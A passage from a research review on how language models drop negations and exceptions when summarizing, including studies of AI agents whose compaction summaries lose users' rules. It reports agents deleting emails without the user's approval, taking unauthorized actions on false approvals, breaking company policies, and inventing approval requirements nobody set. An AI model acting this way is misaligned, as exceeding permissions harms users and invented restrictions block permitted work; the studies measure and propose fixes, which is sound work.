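| Single words | 65.2% | 59.1% |
| Phrases | 65.4% | 59.3% |
| Word parts | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| All three types | 65.3% | 59.3% |

Word parts gave the best result for both models. They raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 14 points, but most of that gain probably had little to do with negation, since the control alone raised it by almost 10. Word parts added about 4 points over the control, and single words added about 1. Llama's largest gain, 0.7 points, was not statistically significant.

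The variety of cues may explain part of the advantage. The word-part examples used 167 different cues, and the most common, "unable", appeared in 10% of them. "Not" made up 42% of the single-word examples. When Tan and Blanco used six cues of each type and the same number of examples per cue, RoBERTa scored 66.4% with word parts and 66.1% with single words. For Llama, however, the gap grew to 4 points, so variety cannot fully explain the advantage.

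A summarizer might benefit from such training because documents often express warnings with words like "unsafe" and "inadvisable". The study did not test this. Its five benchmarks cover question answering, retrieval and entailment.

### What one lost "not" costs

The second explanation concerns the training objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each word of a training text, the model assigns a probability p to the correct next word, and the loss is:

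loss = −ln p

Suppose a training summary has 150 words with an average loss of 0.5 nats per word, for a total of 75 nats. One sentence is "Patients should not drink alcohol", and after "Patients should" the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6. The loss on "not" is therefore 0.51 nats, or about 0.7% of the total.

At this point, a model that picks words at random according to their probabilities will still write something other than "not" four times out of ten. Raising the probability of "not" to 0.99 would cut that to one time in a hundred but reduce the loss by only 0.50 nats. Making each of the other 149 words about 0.3% more probable would reduce the loss by as much.

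| Correct next word | Probability | Loss in nats | Share of 75 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", almost certain | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| "not", fairly likely | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.7% |
| An unusual surname | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.0% |
| "not", almost ruled out | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.1% |

The last row shows a limit of this argument, because training heavily penalizes a model that confidently predicts the wrong polarity. But the penalty depends on how low a probability the model gave the word, not on what happens to a reader who never sees it. A surname can therefore carry six times the penalty of a "not" that forbids alcohol.

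Maynez and colleagues point out that training on word probabilities does not necessarily reward a summarizer for being faithful, because a text can contradict its source and still be probable. They did not measure the effect on negation. Developers also train current chatbots on ratings of whole answers, which could penalize a reversal much more if the rater notices it.

### Penalizing the wrong word

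Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for words that the model should not write. If p is now the probability of an unwanted word, the penalty is:

penalty = −ln(1 − p)

At a probability of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.01 nats. It rises to 0.92 at 0.6 and 2.30 at 0.9.

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, applied this to negation in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words:

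1. A program took sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Humans have a rational soul", and negated them.
2. The model received the original sentence, followed by the negated one with its last word hidden: "Humans do not have a rational ___".
3. Training penalized the model for predicting "soul", which would contradict the first sentence.
4. In other examples, the second sentence was an exact copy of the first, and training kept the model's predictions close to what they had been.

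The average error rate on four sets of negated facts fell from 9% to 4%, while accuracy on the original facts hardly changed. BERT's top prediction for "iOS is not developed by" changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft". Training on the copied sentences alone lowered the error rate only to 8%, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

The benefit carried over unevenly to entailment. Accuracy on examples with negation rose from 65% to 74% in a small dataset, but by less than 2 points in two large ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the longer training on the large datasets made the model forget what it had learned about negation.

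A summarizer would need a different version of this penalty. As with ALiT, penalizing "alcohol" after a negation could lead the model to omit the ban. A developer could instead penalize "drink" immediately after "Patients should" whenever the source prohibits drinking. The training data would then have to mark where each prohibition belongs. The study offers no evidence on whether this would reduce reversals.

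The method also uses the same formula for every fact, whereas Yoon and colleagues require a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) argues that more training cannot fully solve the problem of negation errors. Either a statement or its negation must be true, so a rational observer's probabilities for the two add up to 100%. A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, so it might give "Alcohol is safe" 1%, "Alcohol is not safe" 4% and all other sentences 95%. The paper's remedy is to calculate the probability of a negated statement as one minus that of the positive statement, which raised accuracy on two entailment datasets.

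The mathematics is sound, but we can infer little from it about how often a summary will be wrong. The probability that a model writes a sentence is different from the probability that the sentence is true. The model in this example would still choose the correct statement over its opposite, which is all that summarizing requires.

### Learning from unfaithful summaries

Word-by-word training also depends on the example summaries being worth imitating, and many were not faithful to their sources. XSum, a widely used dataset of more than 226,000 BBC articles, uses each article's journalist-written introductory sentence as its summary. Maynez and colleagues point out that these sentences often contain true information missing from the rest of the article.

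*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) found that 39% of the words in 50 XSum summaries did not appear in the original articles. The figure was 17% for 50 summaries from another news dataset. New words can be harmless paraphrases, so these percentages are not error rates.

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether models copy such additions. Two medical students marked everything in 100 doctor-written patient summaries that the hospital notes did not support. The marked passages may still have been correct, since the doctors knew things that were not in the notes. The researchers then removed or replaced these passages and trained Llama 2 on either the original or the cleaned summaries. They also gave GPT-4 five examples of either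 the original or the cleaned summaries.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the examples reduced hallucinations in both models without making them leave out noticeably more. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with clean ones, which suggests the original examples taught it to add unsupported content. Each row covers only 20 summaries, and the number of hallucinations varied widely, so the true differences could be much smaller.

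This study is the best evidence for any of the training explanations because the researchers changed the cause and measured its effect on summaries. But most of the hallucinations were unsupported additions, not contradictions, and the study does not count reversals, so it helps explain invented advice more than a lost "not".

Unfaithful examples could also teach a model to drop exceptions. If a journalist's summary sentence gives a rule without its exception, the model lowers its loss by leaving the exception out too. It would be easy to check how often XSum summaries omit exceptions by comparing them with the articles that contain one.

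### Why shortening is risky for exceptions

Even a perfectly trained summarizer has to leave things out. A length limit favours main points, and an exception rarely looks like a main point. A leaflet might discuss a medicine's dose in several sections but mention the exception for people with liver disease only once. A model that selects content by how much space the source gives it would keep the dose and drop the exception.

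Two common ways of shortening a sentence also stop being safe when it contains a negation or exception:

- Deleting details usually leaves a true statement. "Two dogs run in a field" entails "dogs run". Deleting an exception, as in the leaflet example, does not.
- Replacing a specific word with a broader one is safe in "she took ibuprofen", which entails "she took a painkiller". "She must not take ibuprofen" does not entail "she must not take painkillers", so the shorter version invents a wider ban.

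Deletion and truth are strongly linked in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed sentences used only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on only one test of sentence pairs, which covered inference from negated sentences. It answered 47% of questions correctly, slightly below chance, on items such as whether not owning a dog means not owning a mammal. Both results come from sentence pairs, and researchers have not measured how often a length limit produces these errors in summaries.

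### Details in the middle of a long source

A passage's position can also affect how accurately a model summarizes it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested this with several models on six datasets. They used a program called MiniCheck to check whether each document, or each section of a long article, supported each sentence of the summary. On four of the datasets, the models generally summarized the beginning and end more faithfully than the middle.

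The middle of an article might contain harder material, so the researchers also moved the most important documents or sections to the beginning, middle or end of the source and had GPT-4o summarize each version. The table shows how faithful the summaries were.

| Source | Average length in words | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 805 | 67.6% | 62.1% | 68.2% |
| Medical articles | 2,850 | 92.6% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
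| News stories | 4,926 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Scientific articles | 5,826 | 91.5% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| SummHay | 87,913 | 62.7% | 66.5% | 84.6% |

Position can matter a great deal, but "lost in the middle" is not a reliable rule. The middle was clearly worst only for MultiXScience, which had the shortest sources. In the longest sources, the end did far better than the beginning or the middle. For medical and scientific articles, position made almost no difference, so the weaker results for their middle sections may come from the content there.

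Like other methods that check a summary's statements against the sources, this one ignores omissions, so a summary that leaves out a warning can still score 100%. It can also miss an exception that appears far from its rule, because it counts a statement as faithful if any one document or section supports it. For example, "Adults may take two tablets" would pass because the dosage section supports it, even if a later section excluded people with liver disease.

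Asking the model to focus on a neglected part helped only sometimes. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle made its summaries more faithful to the middle documents in two datasets. In the medical articles, its summaries were more faithful to the middle when it was told to focus on the top than when it was told to focus on the middle. A user would also need to know where the warning was. Asking for all prohibitions and exceptions avoids this problem, but the experiment did not test that prompt.

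More elaborate methods produced less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt. In one, GPT-4o summarized each document separately and then merged the results. In another, it read the documents in turn and updated a running summary, but it tended either to keep the existing summary or to switch to the newest document. AI agents that repeatedly condense their own notes work in much the same way and can lose a user's rules in the process.

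## Lost and invented rules in AI agents' own summaries

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as editing files, searching the web or sending email. Its instructions, actions and results accumulate in the model's input, and a long task can produce more text than the input can hold. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary so that it can continue. If the user said "don't delete anything until I confirm" and the summary leaves this out, the agent continues without that instruction.

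### How compaction works

A typical cycle, whose central steps *Slipstream* (2026) describes, runs as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task and some rules, and the agent starts work.
2. When the history reaches a set length, the agent pauses.
3. A model, usually the one doing the task, writes a summary of the work so far.
4. The summary replaces the history, and the agent resumes.
5. When the input fills up again, the model summarizes the old summary together with the newer work.

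Compaction makes lost prohibitions unusually easy to count, because researchers know which rules the agent received and can look for each one in the summary. They also have less need to argue about whether a rule belonged there, since a user's rule normally applies until the user withdraws it. Unless the software stores the rules elsewhere, the agent loses any rule the summary omits, and researchers can observe how it behaves without that rule.

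The loss rates do not apply directly to summaries of retrieved pages. An agent writes its summary for its own use and is prompted to include whatever will help it continue, whereas a person who asks about a medicine wants information, which may include the warnings. Compaction also shortens text far more. GPT-4 cut the emergency department notes to a little under a third of their length, while one of the compaction studies below reports summaries about 182 times shorter than the history. Models are more likely to leave out similar kinds of content in both tasks than to leave it out at similar rates.

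### Three rules in a programming task

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents on ProgramBench, where they must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The task has three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message, so after compaction the agent sees them only if its summary restates them. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

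Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each summary for the three rules:

| Model | All three missing | At least one missing | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

One of the researchers also labelled 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet's labels. The two sets of labels matched closely, and most differences were over rules that Sonnet had labelled as kept, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

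On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. A rise like this is expected, because a model that writes a new summary from an old one cannot restore a rule the old one lacks. But part of the rise probably comes from the mix of models. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the study's benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the late summaries come mostly from models that drop more rules.

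A test with a single model avoids this problem. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compact the instruction files of 20 agents, prompting it to keep safety rules. After one round 53% of the rules remained, and after five rounds 10%. The first round therefore removed 47% of the rules, and each later round removed, on average, about a third of those still present.

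### Constraints in real coding sessions

ProgramBench has only three rules, all about cheating. To see what happens to ordinary instructions, Salle and colleagues studied 44 recorded sessions of people working with a coding agent. A language model extracted 269 constraints users had stated before a compaction, and a judge looked for each one in the next summary. The summaries preserved 218 of them (81%), left out 48 and contradicted 3. A second judge, from another company, counted 24.5% as lost, compared with the first judge's 19%.

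The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Add this button | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |

Instructions on how to work and what not to do were lost about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without these instructions, though not correctly. An agent can also work out much of what it is building from the files it has already written, but it can't tell from the files which ones it must not touch.

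The last row counts positive limits, such as "only modify these two files", as well as prohibitions. The numbers are small, with only 39 instructions on how to work.

Contradictions were rare, at about one constraint in 90, while omissions were 16 times as common. In the medical summaries, too, models omitted content more often than they contradicted it. However, the judge counted a contradiction only if the summary stated something that conflicted with the constraint. A summary that keeps "delete the old files" but omits "after I confirm" might therefore count as an omission, although it permits what the user had forbidden.

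### Why another benchmark found 17%

Salle and colleagues also cite a much lower survival rate of about 17%. It comes from the study by Wang and colleagues, which was first published in August 2026 under a different title and with a different name for its benchmark. The two papers therefore report the same result, and a second study has not confirmed it.

Wang and colleagues call their rules side constraints, meaning instructions that leave the task's goal unchanged but limit how the system may pursue it. They added one of 15 such constraints to the first user message of a long history, for example an instruction to draft emails but never send them. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the constraint. The 17% is the plain average of 24 very different results, from eight compaction methods on three kinds of history:

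| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods that write no summary | 0% to 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Three open models, four set-ups | 2.1% to 36.3% | 1.1% to 19.6% | 0% to 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The two methods in the first row keep only the last five turns or delete individual words, so their results don't measure how well models summarize. The open models averaged 9% and GPT-5.4-mini 50%.

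Several other differences help to explain the gap between 17% and 81%:

- **Content.** More than a third of the constraints from the real sessions described what to build, which a side constraint by definition does not. For instructions on how to work and what to leave alone, survival was about 64% and 63%, so these are the fairer figures to compare with 17%.
- **Position.** The benchmark put the constraint at the very start. When the researchers moved it in the tool-use histories, one open model's survival rate rose from 36% at the start to 57% in the middle and 80% at the end.
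- **Length.** The histories had about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. With 10,000 tokens, survival in the tool-use histories reached about 90%.
- **Coherence.** Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so the constraint had little to do with most of what followed, though its wording said that it applied for the rest of the session.
- **Strictness.** The judge of the real sessions accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while the benchmark's judge wanted a stated instruction.

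Artificial histories do not fully explain the gap between the two studies. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes, and no method preserved more than 28.6% of them. GPT-5.4-mini was not tested on these constraints. In ProgramBench, where all the models had the same rules and prompt, the average survival rate was 83% for Claude Opus 4.6, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The choice of model can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two studies.

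Summary length also affects whether rules survive. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports that the survival rate of company and safety rules fell from 88% to 23% when the summary limit was reduced from 300 words to 15. Neither 17% nor 81% is a general survival rate for rules.

### What agents do without the rule

A lost rule can do harm only if the agent has a reason to break it. Wang and colleagues tested such a case, modelled on a reported incident with a real email assistant. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

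The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the rule survived (8%). In one session, the summary omitted the rule and reversed the user's request, describing the task as deleting promotional and spam emails when the user had asked only for suggestions.

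Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary was the same as before, so in some sessions the agent presumably had both the user's rule and a misleading description of the task in its context.

Chen measured the effect across nine rules and seven models. One rule forbade emailing anyone outside the company, and the agent later received a request to send such an email. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. Chen also ran a check on five of the models that included deliberately disrupted summaries. The agents never broke a rule that remained in the summary, but they broke 38% of those that were lost.

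A further experiment with one model, GLM-5.1, supports a causal link between omitting rules from a summary and breaking them. The model broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary left them out, and in none after Chen put them back into the same summary. It broke them in 53% of runs when it worked from another model's summaries, but in only 7% when it worked from its own. Its low violation rate depended on the summaries it wrote rather than on greater caution as an agent.

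Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models are trained to follow general safety rules and often do so even when nobody states them. They aren't trained on a company's own policies, so an agent follows those only while the text is in its input.

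Salle and colleagues found a much weaker effect. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of 24 dropped rules that became relevant again and 26 of 137 kept ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction, so a lost rule cannot explain those violations.

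The studies can both be right, because Chen asked the agent to do what the rule forbade every time, while half of the constraints omitted in Salle and colleagues' real sessions never became relevant again. Chen's figures therefore indicate the risk once an agent has a reason to break the rule, and those of Salle and colleagues are closer to the risk in everyday use.

### Rules that nobody gave

Summaries can also add rules. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied this with small open models on made-up office tasks, such as merging customer records or publishing a report. Each task came with a permission ledger, which listed the actions the agent could take freely, those it must not take, and those that needed approval from a named person. An invented restriction is a statement that an allowed action is forbidden or needs approval. An invented permission is a statement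 that the agent may do something when the ledger and the events so far do not allow it.

| Model | Summaries | Invented restriction | Invented permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

A program first flagged suspicious summaries, and an error then counted only if two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on it. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program did not flag. Two people who checked samples also found more errors than Claude did. Three larger open models had error rates of 0.3% to 1.7% for restrictions and 0% to 0.9% for permissions.

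Many of the invented permissions came from omissions. Of 42 that Chu traced across three sets of tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone gave and then withdrew, and only 5 of those 18 summaries mentioned the withdrawal. In one task, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still reported the approval. A withdrawal works like a late exception, and leaving it out turns a ban into a permission. Another 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as a comment that a certain kind of change did not need approval.

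The restrictions often originated in the agent's earlier reasoning. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks that Chu used to develop the study, that reasoning had connected the action with approval, often as a guess that it might need some, and the agent then presented this as a requirement in its summary. Chu also cites an OpenAI report of a similar case during training, in which an agent obeyed restrictions that the model had invented in an earlier summary.

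### Replaying the agent with an edited summary

An invented rule in a summary may have no effect on what the agent does next. To find out, Chu replayed the work after compaction:

1. The software restored all files and records to the moment of compaction.
2. The agent continued four times from the original summary.
3. It continued four more times from a copy in which neutral filler replaced the sentences with the invented rule.
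4. As a control, it also continued from a copy that changed only other text. For the development tasks and the pre-specified test, the software deleted one other sentence. For all the other sets, it replaced other sentences with similar filler.

If the agent's behaviour changes in step 3 but not in step 4, the invented rule is the likely cause. For restrictions, Chu counted the runs in which the agent asked for confirmation, and for permissions, the runs in which it took an unauthorized action.

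| Invented rule and set of tasks | Original summary | Rule replaced | Other text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, development tasks | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 | 251 of 256 |
| Restriction, pre-specified test | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 126 of 148 |
| Restriction, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 123 of 156 |
| Permission, two sets combined | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 25 of 120 |
| Permission, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

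On the development tasks, replacing the restriction sharply reduced the number of runs with a request. A test on new tasks, which Chu planned in detail in advance, did not confirm the reduction. Requests became less frequent for 8 summaries and more frequent for 5, and a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time if replacing the restriction made no difference (p = 0.58).

The follow-up, which Chu planned after seeing this result, found a decrease for 16 summaries and an increase for 5 (p = 0.027). This is weak support because most of the effect came from one of the two models, and leaving out either of two groups of that model's summaries raises p to 0.096. Running a second test after the first one failed also makes it more likely that a low p-value will occur by chance.

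The new tasks may have differed because of how their restrictions arose. In most cases, the agent had asked to act on the wrong target, such as a misnamed document, and the system had refused. The summary then stated that approval was needed in general. Removing that sentence did not tell the agent which target was allowed, so it often asked again. Among 59 such summaries, replacing the restriction reduced the number of runs with a request from 197 to 190 of 236, while adding the true permission reduced it to 48.

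The results for permissions look stronger. Replacing the false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, while replacing other text made no difference. When the agent continued with its full history instead of a summary, it took no unauthorized actions. But these results combine two sets of runs that Chu pooled only after seeing the data, and every summary that improved came from gpt-oss-20b and from one of four kinds of task. In the later set, replacing unrelated text helped almost as much as replacing the false approval. The evidence suggests that agents act on false approvals, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in other systems.

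### Changing one sentence of the instructions

It was easier to prevent invented restrictions than to measure their effect. The agents' standing instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval" but didn't specify which ones. Chu replaced it with one stating that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it.

Invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the new ones. Chu had specified both tests in advance, and neither drop is plausibly due to chance. On the new tasks, agents asked for approval of allowed actions in 178 of 3,840 runs, down from 485. They asked about actions that needed approval about as often as before (2,199 runs, compared with 2,205), so the change did not simply discourage them from asking.

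The new sentence was true in these tasks because the rules or the request named every required approval. In a workplace with unwritten requirements, the sentence could stop an agent from asking for approval when it should. The change did not significantly affect the number of unauthorized actions, so it does not fix invented permissions.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Telling the model to keep the rules did not reliably preserve them in any of these studies. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every constraint and state it explicitly, the survival rate in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. Several researchers therefore propose storing the rules separately, so that the model never has to summarize them.

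The simplest place to keep a rule is the system message, the standing instructions that many agent programs leave unchanged during compaction. Chen placed the same company rules in different parts of the input. Compaction caused no additional violations of rules in the system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message and by 33 points for rules in tool output. A retrieved document usually reaches an agent as tool output, so its prohibitions lack the system message's protection.

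After each compaction, Chen's method, Constraint Pinning, reinserts rules that arrive elsewhere. It added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in the main test.

Pinning requires the software to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to copy any lasting constraint from each user message to a separate list, which the software adds to the end of every summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, the agent's model chose the one that obeyed the constraint 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54%, close to chance, with the summary alone.

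As described, the software only adds to this list. If a user forbids deletions and later allows them, the list would keep the ban, and the next summary could lose the permission. The agent would then go back to following a rule that no longer applies. Chu's withdrawn approvals are the same problem in reverse. To be reliable, the list would need to record changes to the rules as well as the rules themselves.

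Zerhoudi and colleagues sort everything in an agent's notes into five types and treat each differently. The software can drop past events and shorten preferences, but it must keep constraints in full. A checker then looks for each constraint's negation and the thing it forbids, and restores the original sentence if they are missing. Over five rounds, this preserved 96% of the safety rules.

The sorting step is the weak point, because a constraint that the classifier misses can still be shortened or dropped. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out a treatment without using "not" or "must", so programs that search for such words miss it. The default classifier therefore uses a language model to judge whether removing a sentence could make some action unsafe.

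An agent may act on a false statement in its summary even when it also has an accurate list of permissions. In one experiment, Chu planted a false approval in otherwise correct summaries, and agents acted on it in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions at the end reduced this only to 42 runs, while replacing the false sentence reduced it to 1. Software that stores rules separately would therefore also have to find and remove conflicting sentences from the summary.

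A system that summarizes retrieved pages could do the same and show the source's warnings word for word beside the summary, though none of these studies tested this. It would suit a page with two or three warnings better than a clinical guideline, which may consist largely of rules and exceptions. Copying all of those would leave little to summarize.

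## Detecting reversals with similarity scores and entailment models

An automatic check on summaries can miss a reversal or flag a correct sentence, such as one that states a ban in different words. Scores based on wording tend to do both. Entailment models, which test whether the source supports the summary, do better, but only if they are given the passage that contains the "not".

### Counting shared words with ROUGE

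ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference, usually a human-written summary, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. The F1 version, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives alongside the original recall formula, combines two fractions:

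- precision P = shared words / words in the summary
- recall R = shared words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The reference "Patients must not take the drug with alcohol" has eight words. A summary that drops the "not" has seven, all of them in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 7/8, and F1 is 0.93. The reference has seven pairs of adjacent words and the summary has six. They share five, so F1 for word pairs is 10/13, or 0.77.

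| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients must take the drug with alcohol | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | No |
| Patients may take the drug with alcohol | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 | No |
| Avoid alcohol while on this medicine | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | Yes |

The correct paraphrase shares only the word "alcohol" with the reference. Any cut-off low enough to accept it would also accept both reversals.

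A missing "not" lowers the score even less in a longer text. A summary that matches a 100-word reference except for that one missing word has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.995.

### When adding errors raised the score

In 2020, Gabriel and colleagues tested whether such scores fall as a summary gets worse. They took 500 reference summaries from each of three datasets, inserted up to three errors per summary, and compared the altered summaries with the source texts. One set of errors involved names and pronouns. The other included negated verbs, but the results combine these with other errors, such as swapped adjectives.

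The table shows the scores for the set that includes negations. The last number in each cell is the score of a random summary of a different text.

| Dataset | ROUGE-1: original, with errors, random | BERTScore: original, with errors, random |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 10.61, 10.92, 5.44 | 83.76, 83.26, 80.08 |
| Longer news articles | 14.33, 14.38, 5.85 | 84.36, 83.90, 78.16 |
| Everyday chats | 26.55, 25.58, 5.33 | 84.60, 84.07, 80.79 |

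On both news datasets, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose when the summaries became less accurate. This is likely because negating a verb adds common words such as "did" and "not", which a long article usually contains.

BERTScore, a newer measure, fell on all three datasets, but only by 7% to 14% of the gap between the scores of a correct summary and a random one. The program could not insert three errors in every summary, so it inserted an average of between 1.3 and 1.6.

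FEQA, which turns the summary into questions and answers them from the source, had a similar weakness. Wrong names and pronouns lowered its score on the BBC summaries from 27.87 to 15.81, but the other errors lowered it only to 26.06. If a summary wrongly states that the prime minister "has not engaged" in diplomacy, a question about who has not engaged in it can still lead to the right name.

### Comparing word vectors with BERTScore

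BERTScore gives credit for words that are similar but not identical. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe the calculation:

1. The language model BERT turns every token of the summary and the reference into a vector that depends on the surrounding words.
2. For each token in the reference, a program finds the most similar token in the summary, measured by cosine similarity.
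3. The average of these best matches is the recall. The same calculation in the other direction gives the precision, and the two combine into an F1 score.

For a reference with n tokens x and a summary with tokens y, recall is:

R = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This solves part of the paraphrase problem, because "medicine" can now match "drug". In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". Older word-matching methods give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to the correct "consumers prefer imported cars".

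It helps much less with detecting a lost "not", because the score is still an average over all the words. Suppose seven of the eight words in the alcohol warning match at 0.98, and the closest match for "not" is 0.60. Recall is then 0.93, precision 0.98 and F1 about 0.96. A correct paraphrase whose words match at 0.80 would score lower. An optional setting that gives more weight to rare words would make the problem worse, because "not" is common.

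*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested BERTScore on 373 French sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each sentence received one small edit that changed its legal effect, such as replacing "must" with "may" or removing a "not". The edited sentences scored an average of 0.982 against the originals, on a scale where an exact copy scored 1. An unrelated sentence from the same statutes scored 0.193.

The edit therefore lowered BERTScore by only 2.2% of the gap between its scores for a copy and an unrelated sentence. A simple count of shared words fell by 7.9% of its own gap, so BERTScore was less sensitive to the edit than the cruder method. This makes sense if "must" and "may" have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences.

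The reversed sentence always got a lower BERTScore than the exact copy. This is little help in practice, because a summary is rarely an exact copy and rewording usually lowers the score more than a reversal does.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a model that turns a whole text into one vector. For each of 8,327 texts, the test compared the original with a faithful rewrite and with a near-copy that contained one factual or logical error. The near-copy scored as more similar to the original in 99.58% of cases. The errors included changed names, numbers and conditions, but the paper gives no separate result for negation. The rewrites were also about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their similarity scores.

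Retraining the model on such examples raised its share of correct choices from 0.42% to 29.37% but made it worse at judging real summaries. The correlation between its scores and experts' consistency ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because the model had learned to penalize any missing content.

*MedMeta* (2026) tested a task closer to summarizing retrieved documents. Language models drew conclusions from medical studies, using either the correct evidence or a negated version, and their conclusions were compared with a reference. For four of the six models, the average BERTScore was slightly higher with the negated evidence. All the averages were between 0.835 and 0.855, too close to separate sound conclusions from false ones.

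Training can make similarity scores more sensitive to "not". In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) retrained two models on about 62,000 sentence pairs. Most pairs matched a sentence with either its negation (target score 0) or a correct paraphrase (target score 1). On a separate benchmark, one model's sensitivity to an added negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, on a scale where an unrelated sentence produced a value of about 1. Its sensitivity to swapping a word for its opposite, such as "increased" for "decreased", rose only from 0.07 to 0.24, and its average score on search tasks fell from 43 to 36.

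The paraphrases were important because a model trained only on negated pairs could learn to give every pair a low score. But the method still has to compare the summary with a reference, which a system that answers users' questions doesn't have.

### What an entailment model does

An entailment model needs no reference summary. It takes a passage from the source and a sentence from the summary, and estimates the probability of three labels. If the passage is "Patients must not take the drug with alcohol", the correct labels are:

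| Summary sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Avoid alcohol while on this drug | Entailment: the passage supports it |
| Patients may take the drug with alcohol | Contradiction: the passage rules it out |
| The drug can cause drowsiness | Neutral: the passage does neither |

Some checkers, such as MiniCheck, use only two labels, supported and unsupported. They can flag a reversal but don't distinguish it from an invented detail.

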